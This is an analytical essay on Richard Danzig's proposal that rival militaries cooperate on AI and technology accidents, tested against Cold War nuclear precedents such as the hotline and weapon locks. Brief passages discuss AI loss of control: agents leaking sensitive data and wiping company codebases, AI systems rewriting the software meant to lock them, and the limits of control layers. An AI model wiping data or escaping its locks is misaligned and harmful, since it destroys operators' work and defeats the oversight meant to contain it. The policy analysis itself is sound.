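# Richard Danzig's proposal for joint accident planning with adversaries over AI

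## Why Danzig wants the US military to help its opponents avoid accidents

Richard Danzig's proposal for joint accident planning calls for military rivals to cooperate to prevent accidents with new technologies and to prepare for those that happen anyway. He made the proposal in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and autonomous systems for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig was Secretary of the Navy from November 1998 to January 2001. He then worked mainly as a consultant to the Defense Department and the US intelligence agencies, according to the University of Oxford.

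Danzig wrote for the national security community and shares its main goal, that the United States should have better military technology than any adversary. But he disputes the belief that superiority amounts to security. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded his report as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. It later recommended a further $400,352 for Danzig to present his ideas to US officials and to security leaders abroad.

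Danzig's subject is what he calls loss of control: a technology acts or spreads, or people use it, in ways its makers did not intend. He gives it three sources. One is accident. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, an American nuclear bomb exploded with more force than its designers had estimated, and fallout contaminated over 600 people. Another is emergent effect, an outcome that arises from the interaction of systems and that nobody designed any single part to produce. Danzig's example is the start of the First World War, when railways, telegraphs and plans for mass mobilization together pushed governments to strike first. Germany's plans were so interwoven that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him no. The last source is sabotage, as when hostile users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages.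 (The Bravo and Tay cases come from Freedberg (2018), in *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, an interview with Danzig for the trade news site Breaking Defense that also draws on other material.)

Danzig argues for cooperation because complex technologies fail, deterrence does not prevent accidents, the technologies spread, the effects of their accidents cross borders, and no state can remove the risk alone.

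### Complex technologies fail

Danzig expects complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies to go wrong, and the US military to repeatedly lose control of what it builds. He told Breaking Defense that the people who make the mistakes are often clever, but the systems are too opaque for anyone to understand fully. Military systems are also harder to test than self-driving cars, which can be tested on public roads, because no test can reproduce what an enemy will do to surprise you.

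This is close to sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning there is little slack between steps, the operators have no time to work out what is happening. In 1979, for example, US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after training data entered the system at the same moment as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies Perrow's reasoning to AI agents, which act quickly inside systems that are already complex, and concludes that we should assume "inevitable normal AI accidents". Small accidents have already happened, with agents leaking sensitive information and wiping companies' codebases.

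By contrast, *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces several military accidents to ordinary faults in how the Pentagon buys software. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defense battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a reboot. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long. The failure was not inevitable, and Ding blames a development process in which soldiers try a system only at the end, when it is too late to change the design. The nuclear record is an even harder case for Danzig. Rowan observes in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite a number of close calls.

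Danzig can concede much of this, because his argument requires only that some serious accidents will happen despite efforts to prevent them. Rowan herself holds that the risk can never be fully eliminated, and Ding grants that even closely involved operators cannot foresee every use of a system. Ding's evidence also helps the proposal in one respect. If every accident were inevitable, rivals could only prepare for the aftermath, but militaries can teach each other how to avoid accidents that better design would have prevented.

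Danzig also holds that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. He may well be right, but then he can't show how much safer the United States would be if it helped an opponent, or whether the added safety would outweigh the drawbacks of helping.

### Deterrence does not stop accidents

Danzig writes in the CNAS summary that deterrence, the standard justification for technological superiority, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Threatening retaliation will not correct a software error. He also expects the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of accidents, because new technologies soon proliferate, and more systems then interact in more complicated ways.

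The premise that threats of retaliation can't prevent loss of control is a little too broad. One of Danzig's three sources of loss of control is sabotage, which is deliberate, so the threat of reprisal can discourage it, at least when the victim can tell who did it. Fear of retaliation also gives a government a reason to guard against accidents that an enemy might mistake for an attack. But a government that wants to prevent accidents may still not know how.

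Forces ready to retaliate can also escalate an accident. CNAS (2022) warned that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. Danzig described a similar case in a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. If an opponent develops an AI system for cyberattack and an attack arrives, the victim may not know whether the opponent ordered it or the system went out of control, like a pathogen escaping from a laboratory.

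### New technology spreads, perhaps to less careful owners

Danzig makes two claims about proliferation and supports one much better than the other. The better-supported claim, that military technology spreads, is well documented. Other states acquired the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft after the first owner did. His report reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, used before starting a program. It covers how long a major competitor would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

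Danzig also claims in the summary that the new owners will probably set lower safety goals than the United States does and spend less on safety. He gives no evidence for this there or in the 2018 interview.

Some history supports Danzig. Podvig (2025) reports in *False alarms and incidents* that early Soviet nuclear weapons had no blocking devices comparable to American permissive action links (coded locks that prevent unauthorized arming), and that the Soviet Union introduced such devices only much later. But Castle Bravo and the accidents that Ding examines were American. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists reasons why the US military overrates its own new systems, including a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services, and program managers who misrepresent their projects to win money. A writer in China-US Focus calls on China and the United States to seek dialogue so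 that loss of control over military AI does not harm national security or stability, which shows concern about the risk but is not evidence about China's safety record.

Planning together would make sense even if every rival were as careful as the United States, because more owners means more systems that can fail or interact badly. Helping a rival, however, makes sense only where the helper knows something about safety that the rival does not.

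### Accidents cross borders

Danzig argues that the US has an interest in its rivals' safety because pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation that other countries release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs".

Danzig's argument for helping opponents does not apply to every accident. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, partly because of confusing navigation software, and ten American sailors died. A rival had no reason to help prevent that collision, and a cynical one might have welcomed it. Danzig's list also groups pathogens and computer viruses, which copy themselves, with dangers such as a targeting program that misidentifies a truck, which harms whoever is near the truck.

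An accident can affect other countries in two ways. It can spread physically or through networks, or another government can mistake it for an attack. The second can happen without self-copying technology, and it includes many accidents that would otherwise stay local. Ding considers an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. Danzig's premise is therefore sound for accidents that spread or look hostile, and a joint plan would have to specify which accidents it covers.

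Some people on both sides accept that much. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe traveling to China as private researchers in spring 2026 to make the American case about AI loss of control. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a contributor reports a growing recognition among Chinese and American experts that some AI risks are too large for any one country. These conversations are unofficial, and governments may weigh the matter differently.

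### No state can remove the risk alone

Danzig wants the United States to do more by itself to limit accidents. He would shift some of the military's effort from preparing for attack to planning for accidents. He would have outside "red teams" look for errors and have engineers design systems that fail safely, recover, and include off switches. (The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, set it to shut down after a certain time.) But he expects these measures only to dampen the increase in accidents and soften their effects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly says that, in projects where AI systems would build better AI systems, layers of control lower the probability of an uncontrolled outcome but do not eliminate it.

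Danzig rejects the argument that a person can always stop the machine. In his judgment, having a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's action before it takes effect, offers "little and declining benefit" because that person usually knows only what the machine reports. An officer who approves a shot after seeing a hostile aircraft on a screen has checked nothing independently. By 2025 Danzig was making the same point about nuclear war, where a president has perhaps 30 minutes to decide whether to answer an incoming attack and relies throughout on satellites and models he is unlikely to understand.

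The standard case is the Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense counted 11 Patriot launches, two of which brought down allied aircraft. In the first, the computer classified a British Tornado as hostile, the crew did not override it in time, and both airmen died. The Army then ordered its batteries out of automatic mode. One unit misunderstood a later order and accidentally switched the mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for 35 years, concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. The general then in charge of the Army's air defense artillery complained of crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal.

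The Patriot case alone may not support the whole argument, for two reasons. First, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a human *override*, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes. A crew that can veto a shot in the seconds before launch has a weaker role than one whose approval the system must wait for, so the Tornado case is evidence against vetoes more than against approval. Second, the failure had remedies. Ding traces it to the software's design, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS system to examine how an organization's procedures affect its crews' tendency to over-trust machines.

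The case for human approval comes from nuclear close calls. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming missiles and reported it up the chain as a false alarm. Chatham House writes that he trusted his gut feeling and also knew from experience that Soviet warning systems were patchy. But people do not always restrain machines or each other. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, which defends human judgment, recounts that almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes during the Cuban missile crisis.

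Petrov was useful because he had grounds for doubt that did not come from the screen. Danzig's important claim here is that the benefit of human approval is "declining." As systems become faster and more reliable, operators have less time to doubt them and fewer occasions to learn when they should. Calling the benefit "little" seems too strong, at least for slow decisions with enormous stakes, where one refusal can matter more than a thousand routine approvals. But even on a generous view, human approval leaves some accidents unprevented, which is enough for this step of the argument. American operators also cannot veto a Chinese or Russian launch.

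### The five instruments

Danzig argues that the United States "must work with its opponents" and names five ways to do it. The summary lists all five in one sentence without defining them, so the definitions here follow ordinary usage.

| Instrument | What it consists of | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed reporting system | Incident notification: a duty or channel for telling another state promptly that something has gone wrong | The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 |
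| Shared controls | Safety devices or methods that one state helps another to adopt because it gains from the other's safety | Coded locks for nuclear weapons |
| Common (or joint) contingency plan | Steps that rivals agree in advance to take, and to refrain from, if an accident happens | A promise to hold fire while both sides investigate (hypothetical) |
| Norm | A shared expectation about conduct, without legal force | Matching US and Chinese statements in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons |
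| Treaty | A binding legal commitment, often with a way to check compliance | Nuclear arms control agreements |

Shared controls apply before an accident, while notification tells the other government what happened after one. A contingency plan is meant to settle in advance what that government will do next. This requires much more of both sides, because each has to limit its own response before it knows the facts. Norms and treaties differ in legal force, and either could include shared controls, notification or contingency plans. In practice, norms and treaties can be hard to tell apart. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* would not call the 2024 statements an agreement, only a sign that both countries have the same intent.

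In the 2018 interview, Danzig said the United States should plan with "potential competitors or opponents" so that both sides understand the risks of a mistake, find ways to reduce them, and deal with mistakes when they arise. This is the closest he comes in the interview to describing a contingency plan, and he does not say who would draft it, what would trigger it or what each side would have to give up. On reporting and treaties, he relies on Cold War precedents such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and he admits that arms control required laborious negotiation and extensive verification and produced imperfect results.

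Even if all of Danzig's premises are true, cooperation could fail because an opponent might not keep its side of the bargain. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and that AI regulation would hurt the United States more than China. Trade is an imperfect guide to accidents, because a country gains by cheating on a tariff but endangers itself by leaving out a safety lock. The objection is strongest against treaties that limit what a state may build. It also has some force against agreements to report accidents, since a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing one. It is weakest against sharing safety controls, which the recipient has its own reasons to use.

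### Danzig's later work

Before 2018, Danzig had already proposed talking to rivals about technical failure. In an earlier report on cyber risks, he advocated discussions with Russia and China about insecure software in nuclear command and warning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*.

His more recent work on AI has a different emphasis. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Danzig (2025) warns US decision-makers that they urgently need to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. The paper's abstract does not mention planning with opponents. In the ChinaTalk interview about the paper, he described an AI cyberattack that might be an accident and asked how people would respond, but he did not answer the question or bring up his proposal.

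He pressed for speed instead. The first country to use AI in cybersecurity gains a "significant but perishable" advantage, he said, because it can patch its own systems early and plant exploits in an opponent's software as a deterrent. Planting exploits is hard to reconcile with his 2018 advice. Hidden code in a rival's systems adds another opaque interaction that can go wrong, and the rival cannot make the code safe if it does not know about it.

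## How the United States shared nuclear safety measures with rivals

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up channels for warning each other of nuclear accidents. At the height of the conflict, American officials also shared a simple idea for keeping weapons locked, but the United States shared complex controls only with Russia, after the Cold War had ended. The two enemies found it easier to agree on communication than on shared controls. Danzig's list of instruments in the CNAS summary includes both kinds of cooperation, as reporting systems and shared controls.

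### The hotline

Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement* (1963) traces the hotline to a decade of worry about surprise attack and accidental war. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958 ended inconclusively. In September 1961 President Kennedy proposed further measures in a disarmament program at the United Nations. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963. It carried typed text, which leaves less room for mishearing than a telephone call and gives the reader time to translate and think.

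Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the planes were in the air, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for the start of an American intervention. Russia Matters reports that President Obama also used the line in October 2016, to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election.

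The 1963 agreement created a channel without any duty to report accidents over it. That duty came eight years later.

### What the 1971 agreement requires

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) is a short treaty of unlimited duration, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Washington on September 30, 1971. Its main duties are these:

- Each side maintains and improves its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, as it thinks necessary.
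- Each side immediately notifies the other of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.
- Each side immediately notifies the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war.
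- Each side gives advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.
- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side acts so as to reduce the chance that the other will misread its actions, and may ask the other for information.

For urgent messages the two sides are to rely mainly on the hotline.

This agreement is the closest precedent for the joint contingency plan that Danzig wants, because it settles some of what a government will do after an accident as well as what it will report. But the specific steps apply to the government whose weapon is involved. If a Soviet missile had flown toward Alaska by mistake, Moscow would have had to warn Washington and try to destroy the missile, but Washington would have had no duty to hold fire while it checked Moscow's account. The United States also could not have fully carried out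 the duty to destroy its own weapons, because its ballistic missiles on alert carried no device for blowing them up in flight.

The treaty also lets the government that has had the accident decide whether the event could create a risk of war, and no inspector checks that decision. A government that has quickly dismissed its own alarm can easily conclude that it has nothing to report. The outside world learned only in the 1990s about the Soviet false alarm that Petrov dismissed in September 1983. Yet the alarm probably passed automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, according to Podvig, and a high-level commission later investigated it for the defense minister.

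The arrangements improved over time. In June 1985 the two countries signed a "common understanding" relating to the 1971 agreement during a session of the standing commission that also reviewed their arms control treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) then gave each capital an office for exchanging notices, including those of missile launches, so routine messages no longer had to share a line meant for emergencies and staff on both sides had regular practice in sending them.

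### Notification in practice

In October 1986 a fire broke out several hundred miles from Bermuda on the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles. Moscow informed the United States immediately, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, assured President Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination. His message arrived two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reports that Reagan offered help and that the White House praised Moscow for its speed. The submarine sank after three days.

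This is how notification should work, but the treaty may have had little to do with it. If Moscow's assurances were right, no detonation was possible, so the treaty arguably didn't require a report. Explanations from the time are political. Five months earlier, the Soviet government had badly damaged its reputation by hiding the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, and both leaders were preparing for a summit. "Seems Chernobyl had an effect," Reagan wrote in his diary (Reagan Foundation, *Diary Entry*, 1986). The Soviet government told the truth quickly when it wanted good relations, so the case offers less reassurance about a government that doesn't want them.

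A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a large scientific rocket toward the North Pole, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the announcement most likely never reached the radar's operators. Norway later changed its procedures. Podvig finds it very doubtful that President Yeltsin came close to ordering a nuclear strike, as popular versions of the story claim, because the evidence suggests that nobody activated the president's "nuclear suitcase" that day.

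Another of Podvig's cases shows the limits of the 1971 agreement between two countries, which did not include China. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program during a visit by a senior party official, without telling his superiors. The program's data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff before an army command center called it off, about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

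### How a permissive action link works

The best-known control that the United States shared is the permissive action link, or PAL. A nuclear weapon detonates as designed only if the right electrical signals reach its firing system, and a PAL blocks those signals until someone enters a code held by a higher command. Soldiers can therefore guard, move and even mount a weapon they cannot set off.

The earliest version, Category A, was an electromechanical switch in the arming circuit that worked like a combination lock. Someone who knew the wiring and had enough time might have bypassed it. Later versions used longer codes and limited the number of wrong guesses. Category F, the most advanced, uses a 12-digit code and can disable the weapon after repeated wrong guesses. Engineers bury these devices deep inside the warhead, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass them and would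 probably ruin it.

This difference matters for sharing because a visitor can explain the principle of Category A in a short conversation, but an engineer has to know how the surrounding warhead fits together to build something like Category F.

Permissive action links (PALs) guard mainly against unauthorized use, such as by a rogue officer or a thief. Other features, including switches that fail safely in a fire, guard against a weapon detonating in an aircraft crash. PALs are therefore a precedent for only part of what Danzig means by loss of control, and arguably the part that is easiest to specify, because it is clear what it means for a weapon to be locked.

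### What the United States told the Soviet Union

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) for its own purposes. In the early 1960s it kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on its allies' aircraft and missiles, and officials worried about who could fire them. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains a May 1962 memorandum laying out options for President Kennedy and a June plan by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a crash program to fit PALs to weapons in Europe.

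Within months, American officials were telling the Soviets about the idea. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed American safeguards in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962. Americans also raised the subject with Soviet counterparts through the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. They reasoned, as Danzig does, that if a Soviet officer launched a missile without permission, it would land on the United States.

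The United States shared the concept of weapon locks but not the devices themselves, and it is unclear how much difference the concept made. Podvig says that Soviet blocking devices arrived late but gives no date, and he warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary. The Soviet Union might well have reached the idea alone. At first it had less need of locks, because a special branch of the military stored most warheads away from the missiles and bombers that would carry them. That changed in the second half of the 1960s, when crews began to have custody of missiles in silos with the warheads attached. Soviet designers at the time were already aiming to make unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

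A Soviet engineer who had heard of permissive action links (PALs), the American locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, would have had a head start on designing similar ones. But the case for American influence rests on the Soviet locks having come later, and the Soviet Union could have invented them independently because its leaders feared their own officers.

### Why complex devices were harder to share

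Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who also studied military software accidents, examined this history in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He asked why the United States sometimes helps rivals secure their nuclear weapons and sometimes refuses, even when it would benefit from their safety. He compared four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Country | Period | Technology | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
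| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | Simple | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Ding's explanation is based on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down and have to learn by working together. Sharing a simple method requires little of it, so the United States could explain the basic idea of a PAL in a speech with almost no risk to its secrets. For a complex device, engineers have to meet repeatedly and discuss how it fits into a particular weapon. In doing so, the helper may reveal how its own warheads work, and the recipient may expose a weakness or install a device that the helper has secretly tampered with. Ding argues that earlier technical contact makes these risks tolerable, because the specialists have learned whom they can trust and how to work together without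 giving away secrets.

Russia is Danzig's example of successful cooperation on nuclear safety. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the heads of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992. When the United States and Russia took up warhead safety in 1994, many of the people involved already knew each other.

One of their joint projects, TOBOS, developed a system for monitoring warheads. Such a system has an advantage over an advanced PAL because much of it can sit outside the weapon. Sensors can show whether somebody has moved or opened a container, or whether it has become dangerously hot, without showing what the warhead inside looks like. The laboratories also worked under a 1994 agreement that covered the exchange of unclassified information. The partners could therefore develop the common parts together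 while each country dealt with the secret parts of its own arsenal, so the project required some trust, but not much.

The United States did not share permissive action links (PALs) with China or Pakistan. In *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported that the Clinton administration judged it too risky to share the technology with China. The United States later gave Pakistan equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles to help guard its arsenal, but withheld PALs, citing legal restrictions. The Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons.

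RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the PAL case, much as Ding does, that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. This lesson fits Russia in the 1990s better than the Soviet Union in 1962, when the United States needed only a speech to share the idea.

Ding's account is plausible, but four cases can't separate the effect of trust between engineers from that of relations between governments. Russia in 1994 was poor, friendly and in need of help, and Washington feared that Russian weapons would go missing. Almost any theory would predict more cooperation with that Russia than with China, especially in 1999, when allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage had Congress in an uproar. China also doesn't fit well with the view that contact builds trust. According to the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA),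 the United States helped lay the foundation of China's nuclear safety and security system, and China's weapons establishment once welcomed American access to its most sensitive facilities. Ding could reply that contact between the weapons laboratories was still new when the scandal broke. Even so, it seems that technical contact can make sharing possible without protecting it from politics.

Danzig finds the pattern discouraging because the one clear success with a complex technology involved a country that had temporarily stopped being an opponent.

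Ding also set out to explain when countries share safety technology, not whether it prevents accidents, and there is little evidence on the second question. Podvig thinks the most important protection against inadvertent use was perhaps the Soviet decision not to rely on launching missiles on warning alone. He also describes how Moscow brought home thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons around the time of the Soviet collapse, apparently without an accident, though he allows that some incidents may have gone unreported. This was the most dangerous move the weapons went through, and Moscow did most of the work before any Western assistance arrived. American help may have made Russian weapons safer after that.

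### Whether safer weapons are kept at higher readiness

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has suggested that helping other states lock their nuclear weapons could backfire. Leaders want a nuclear weapon to work only when they order its use, and to work reliably then. A state without good locks may keep its weapons in pieces or far from its missiles, which makes them hard to steal but slow to use. If that state gets permissive action links (PALs), its leaders may feel safe enough to assemble the weapons and hand them to troops in the field. The locks would better protect each weapon against a rogue officer, but the arsenal as a whole could be more dangerous in a crisis.

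The objection was especially strong for Pakistan, which was widely believed to store its weapons unassembled. The argument for helping anyway was that unauthorized use was the greater danger. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told The New York Times in 2007 that the United States should share PALs with any country that acquires nuclear weapons, because it matters most that the people holding the weapons cannot use them without permission.

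Agnew's reply is strong if the recipient would keep its weapons ready anyway. It is weaker if the lock persuades the recipient to do so, and an outsider can seldom know which is true. Refusing to share the locks also may not have prevented Pakistan from getting them, since Pakistani officials say their country has developed its own coded controls. Feaver's point supports choosing the right kind of help more than it supports giving none. Fences, guards and alarms at a storage site make stored weapons safer, which gives a government some reason to leave them there. The help the United States gave Pakistan was closer to this kind.

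### What the number of nuclear powers shows

Danzig also points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons. This is an achievement, given that the US Defense Department predicted in 1963 that eight more countries would acquire them, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni 2021). Several countries have since given up covert programs, and South Africa dismantled half a dozen finished weapons.

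The number of nuclear powers measures how far the weapons spread, and is weak evidence of how well their owners cooperated on accidents. Nine countries could have the weapons without cooperating at all. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers give the main credit for limiting the spread to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. The Pentagon listed cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure among the things that might hold countries back. Hotlines and coded locks do little to change any of these. Limiting the spread also reduces the accident problem indirectly, because fewer arsenals mean fewer chances for an accident and fewer governments to warn when one happens.

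Efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons can hinder efforts to make them safer. The nonproliferation treaty forbids the recognized nuclear powers to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and it does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear power. Helping Pakistan build locks into its warheads could therefore violate the treaty.

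## Whether the nuclear precedent carries over to AI

Nuclear cooperation depended on five conditions:

- Each side feared the other's accidents.
- The safety measure did not make the weapon more powerful.
- One side could share the measure without giving away secrets.
- The recipient could trust that it held no hidden backdoor.
- Governments controlled the weapons and would know if one failed.

Danzig concedes that nuclear weapons were the easier case. A nuclear weapon cannot think for itself, copy itself or change the code that controls it, according to the interview in Breaking Defense, and nobody uses one to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government can't count copies of a program the way it can count its warheads. A software lock is of little use if the system can rewrite the software. And a commander who gets all his information through AI may have to rely on that same AI to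 find out that it is faulty.

### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, the former IARPA director whose checklist Danzig reproduced, has nevertheless called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". A permissive action link (PAL) is attractive because it protects a country even when its rival is the one using it.

Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and which reported in March 2021. One chapter of its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends research on features that would stop unauthorized people from operating or reprogramming advanced autonomous weapons. The United States would build these features into its own weapons and "potentially share them with Russia and China". The chapter's online summary does not mention sharing them.

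Engineers could probably build a lock of this kind. On an armed drone, they could attach it to the weapon release, outside the software that picks targets, so it would work however complicated that software was. It would protect against a thief or a rogue unit. But it would not have stopped the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, because their crews were authorized to operate them. In most of the AI accidents that worry Danzig, the right people are likewise in charge and the system does the wrong thing. A lock against those accidents would have to recognize a bad decision, which is much harder than recognizing a wrong code.

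### Fear of the other side's accidents

American officials once worried about unauthorized Soviet launches, and NSCAI gives reasons to worry about other countries' AI. Russia sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and China exports armed drones, including one whose manufacturer advertises autonomous lethal strikes. Neither country has published anything like the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve a lethal system before it is developed and again before it is fielded.

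This is more support than Danzig offered for his claim that rivals will be less careful, but it isn't strong. A government can keep strict rules secret, and the commission admits it does not know whether Russia and China have such procedures.

A government may also fear defeat more than accidents. On a panel in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that if an adversary's systems might act faster than people can, a military will want to keep up, even if that means using systems that are not yet secure or robust.

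Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that how strongly a government feels this pressure depends largely on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government has little reason to hand nuclear decisions to fast and unproven machines unless it doubts that its weapons would survive such an attack. Horowitz grants that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in their nuclear forces.

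If he is right, the rivals with the most dangerous systems may also be the least willing to slow down. Warning them about accidents won't change much if they already know the danger and think a surprise attack would be worse. But even a nervous government does not want to start a nuclear war by mistake. Horowitz cites the 2024 American and Chinese statements on human control of nuclear weapons as a sign of that shared interest. The condition therefore seems to hold for AI in or near nuclear forces, and for accidents that another country could mistake for an attack.

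### Separating safety from capability

A PAL adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, but many AI safety methods make a system more useful as well as safer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The overlap is even clearer in weapons. Targeting software that seldom mistakes a truck for a missile launcher is both safer and a more effective weapon, so the United States does not want to give it to the Chinese army.

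Rivals could look for measures that add nothing to performance, such as off switches, locks on the weapon release, or rules about how close an unmanned ship may come to a foreign one. But most of these would not make the system's errors less frequent. The United States could prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons without making them more effective, whereas much of the danger with AI is that the system is unreliable, and making it more reliable also makes it more capable. This seems to me the most serious gap in the analogy.

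### Sharing without exposing secrets

Bucknall and colleagues wrote the most direct study of what rivals can safely work on together. They judge four areas of technical work against four risks: that cooperation will advance the most capable AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
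| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because they record what all the parties already know. Their main drawback is that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

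Verification checks a claim that someone has already made, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. The parties can agree beforehand on what inspectors may look at. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data center might still see more than they came to check, including how its owners protect it.

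Cooperating on evaluations is riskier because finding out the worst a model can do requires techniques for drawing out its full ability, and a rival can use those techniques to get more out of its own models. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons can also require specialist knowledge that no government wants to hand over. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, can be used for almost anything, so a partner could divert it to building something dangerous.

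These ratings are the judgments of Bucknall and colleagues, who did not set out to measure how much good cooperation in each area would do. Protocols are safe to share because nobody learns much from them, but that also limits how much safer they can make anyone. The idea of locking nuclear weapons was also easy to share in 1962, and it is unclear whether it changed what Soviet engineers did.

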